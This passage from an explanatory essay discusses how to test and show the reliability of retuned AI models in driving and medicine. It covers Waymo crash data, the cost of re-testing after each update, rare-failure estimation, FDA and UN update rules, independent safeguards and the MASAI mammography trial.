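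The comparisons also have known weaknesses. People don't report many minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report almost any contact. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit every city. It doesn't adjust the human serious-injury rate, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

These miles are the best evidence that an AI system can be reliable in dangerous work, but they don't show how much any one training method contributed. The data also became available only after the cars were on the road. Waymo describes the crash data as a retrospective check. It uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, to decide whether its software is ready. Yang and colleagues list the lack of testing on real vehicles as an open problem for driving models tuned after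 imitation training.

### Why each round of tuning weakens earlier evidence

Waymo has updated its software while accumulating those miles, so the record covers a series of versions. The same problem affects any model that developers keep tuning. If they test a model on 30,000 cases without a failure and then tune it again, the test result is for the previous version.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why developers can't simply rely on the old version's record to show that a repaired version is reliable. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse than the original it might be. To be confident that the repair did no harm, developers have to run the new version for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused.

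Their data also show that each further gain in reliability takes more testing. While engineers tested and repaired a command and control system, its average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6, but total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. Frequent faults tend to appear first, and once engineers remove them, the remaining faults are rarer and each repair helps less. For some large systems, the next repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

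A programmer who repairs ordinary software can at least see which lines changed. Preference tuning adjusts many of a model's parameters at once and can affect cases unrelated to the preference pairs. The infertility model's diagnoses got much worse while most of its other answers hardly changed.

A good track record helps less than developers might hope. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all of its $n$ previous uses. For an observer with no other information, the chance that it will succeed again is

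$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

If a developer has tuned a model safely eight times, the ninth round has a 90% chance of being safe too. The remaining 10% chance of releasing a damaged model is too high for a hospital to accept without a new test.

Developers can reuse expert checks of the old version wherever the new version gives exactly the same answer. If 27,000 of 30,000 test answers are unchanged, experts need to check only the other 3,000. This works well for choices from a fixed list, such as triage categories, but poorly for written reports, whose wording may change in almost every case. The cases also stop being a fair test once developers use the results to guide further tuning.

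Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 cases has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If a team tests 14 such versions, each on new cases, there is a 51% chance that at least one will have a clean record. Developers can easily do this by accident during tuning, because they often save many copies of a model and release the one with the best results. They need to test the chosen copy again on cases that played no part in the choice.

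### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Developers need fewer test cases if they test known dangers more often than they occur in practice and then correct the results for how rare those dangers are, a method called importance sampling. Suppose one kind of dangerous scene makes up 0.03% of driving scenes, and a model fails in 10% of them. Testing 1,000 of these dangerous scenes would estimate the failure rate to within about two percentage points. Multiplying the two rates gives three such failures per 100,000 driving scenes.

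The result is only as accurate as the estimate of how common the danger is. If the true share is 0.06%, the real failure rate is twice as high as calculated. The estimate also leaves out dangers that nobody has listed, however common they are.

Another approach is to have an AI judge screen a large number of outputs, so that experts check only the ones it flags. This finds failures with less work for experts, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed. By the rule of three, experts would also have to check about 30,000 of the unflagged outputs to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them are failures.

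Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared. For each test question, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, even when it was tiny. The highest probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, so they could extrapolate the trend. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

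Such a forecast could use a test of 1,000 questions to give a useful warning about the first million. But it is weaker evidence than a clean record over a million questions, because it assumes that the trend will continue and that real users will ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test. It also needs a precise definition of a harmful answer, which is easier to write for instructions to make a dangerous chemical than for a subtly wrong radiology report.

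### What regulators ask of updated models

Regulators used to assume that a product would stay much the same after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical software, and an important change normally requires a new application. A 2022 law lets the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product. If a later change follows the plan, the company can release it without applying again.

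In its final guidance on these plans for AI, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks a company to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will collect data and retrain and test each new version, and assess the benefits and risks. The company has to decide in advance what result counts as a pass, and it should not release a version that falls short. The changes must also keep the product within its intended use, so a company could plan to retune an X-ray model on new reports but could not use the plan to turn it into a model that recommends cancer treatment.

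Setting the pass mark in advance stops a company from choosing a convenient test after seeing the results. However, the guidance does not set a minimum number of test cases. Testing each version on 500 scans can detect a large drop in accuracy on common diagnoses but will probably miss a new error that occurs once in 2,000 scans.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to cars in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. Before each update, carmakers must assess whether it affects a system that regulators have approved, and record the assessment. If the update does affect one, they must return to the approval authority. The United States does not use this system, since carmakers there certify their own vehicles. The regulation requires carmakers to consider whether old evidence still applies, but it does not settle how much new evidence a retuned driving model needs.

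### Safeguards outside the model

If nobody can show that a model is reliable enough on its own, engineers can add safeguards so that the system's safety doesn't depend on the model alone. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British nuclear guideline that never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants that needed more safety had to add separate protection. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping such safeguards simple and as independent of the main system as possible, which also makes them easier to test.

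A checker adds much more safety if its failures are independent of the model's. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one case out of 100, and a checker misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, an error gets through once in 10,000 cases, and developers can establish both rates with a few hundred tests each. But if the checker tends to fail on the same cases as the model and misses half of the model's errors, an error gets through once in 200 cases.

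Separately written programs often fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of the same program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Two language models trained on similar text are likely to fail together too, so a developer has to measure how often the checker catches the model's actual errors.

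Some safeguards choose between outputs without changing the model. Yang and colleagues describe driving systems in which a model proposes several paths and a separate program, the verifier, scores them and picks the best:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} v(x, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of proposed paths for the scene $x$, and $v$ is the verifier's score. If every proposed path is dangerous, the verifier still picks one, so the system also needs a minimum score below which it slows down or stops. This rule makes the system abstain even if nobody has trained the model to. It takes extra computing time and causes some unnecessary stops.

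In medicine, the usual safeguard is human review, and breast cancer screening provides one of the best measurements of how much work it takes. The MASAI trial in Sweden, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026, included about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored the mammograms for risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. The AI was an image classifier, not a preference-tuned model, but the same division of work could suit either.

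The researchers counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, some of which the screening had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This was enough to show that the new system was not meaningfully worse, but the trial would have needed about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, but the saving was limited because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.
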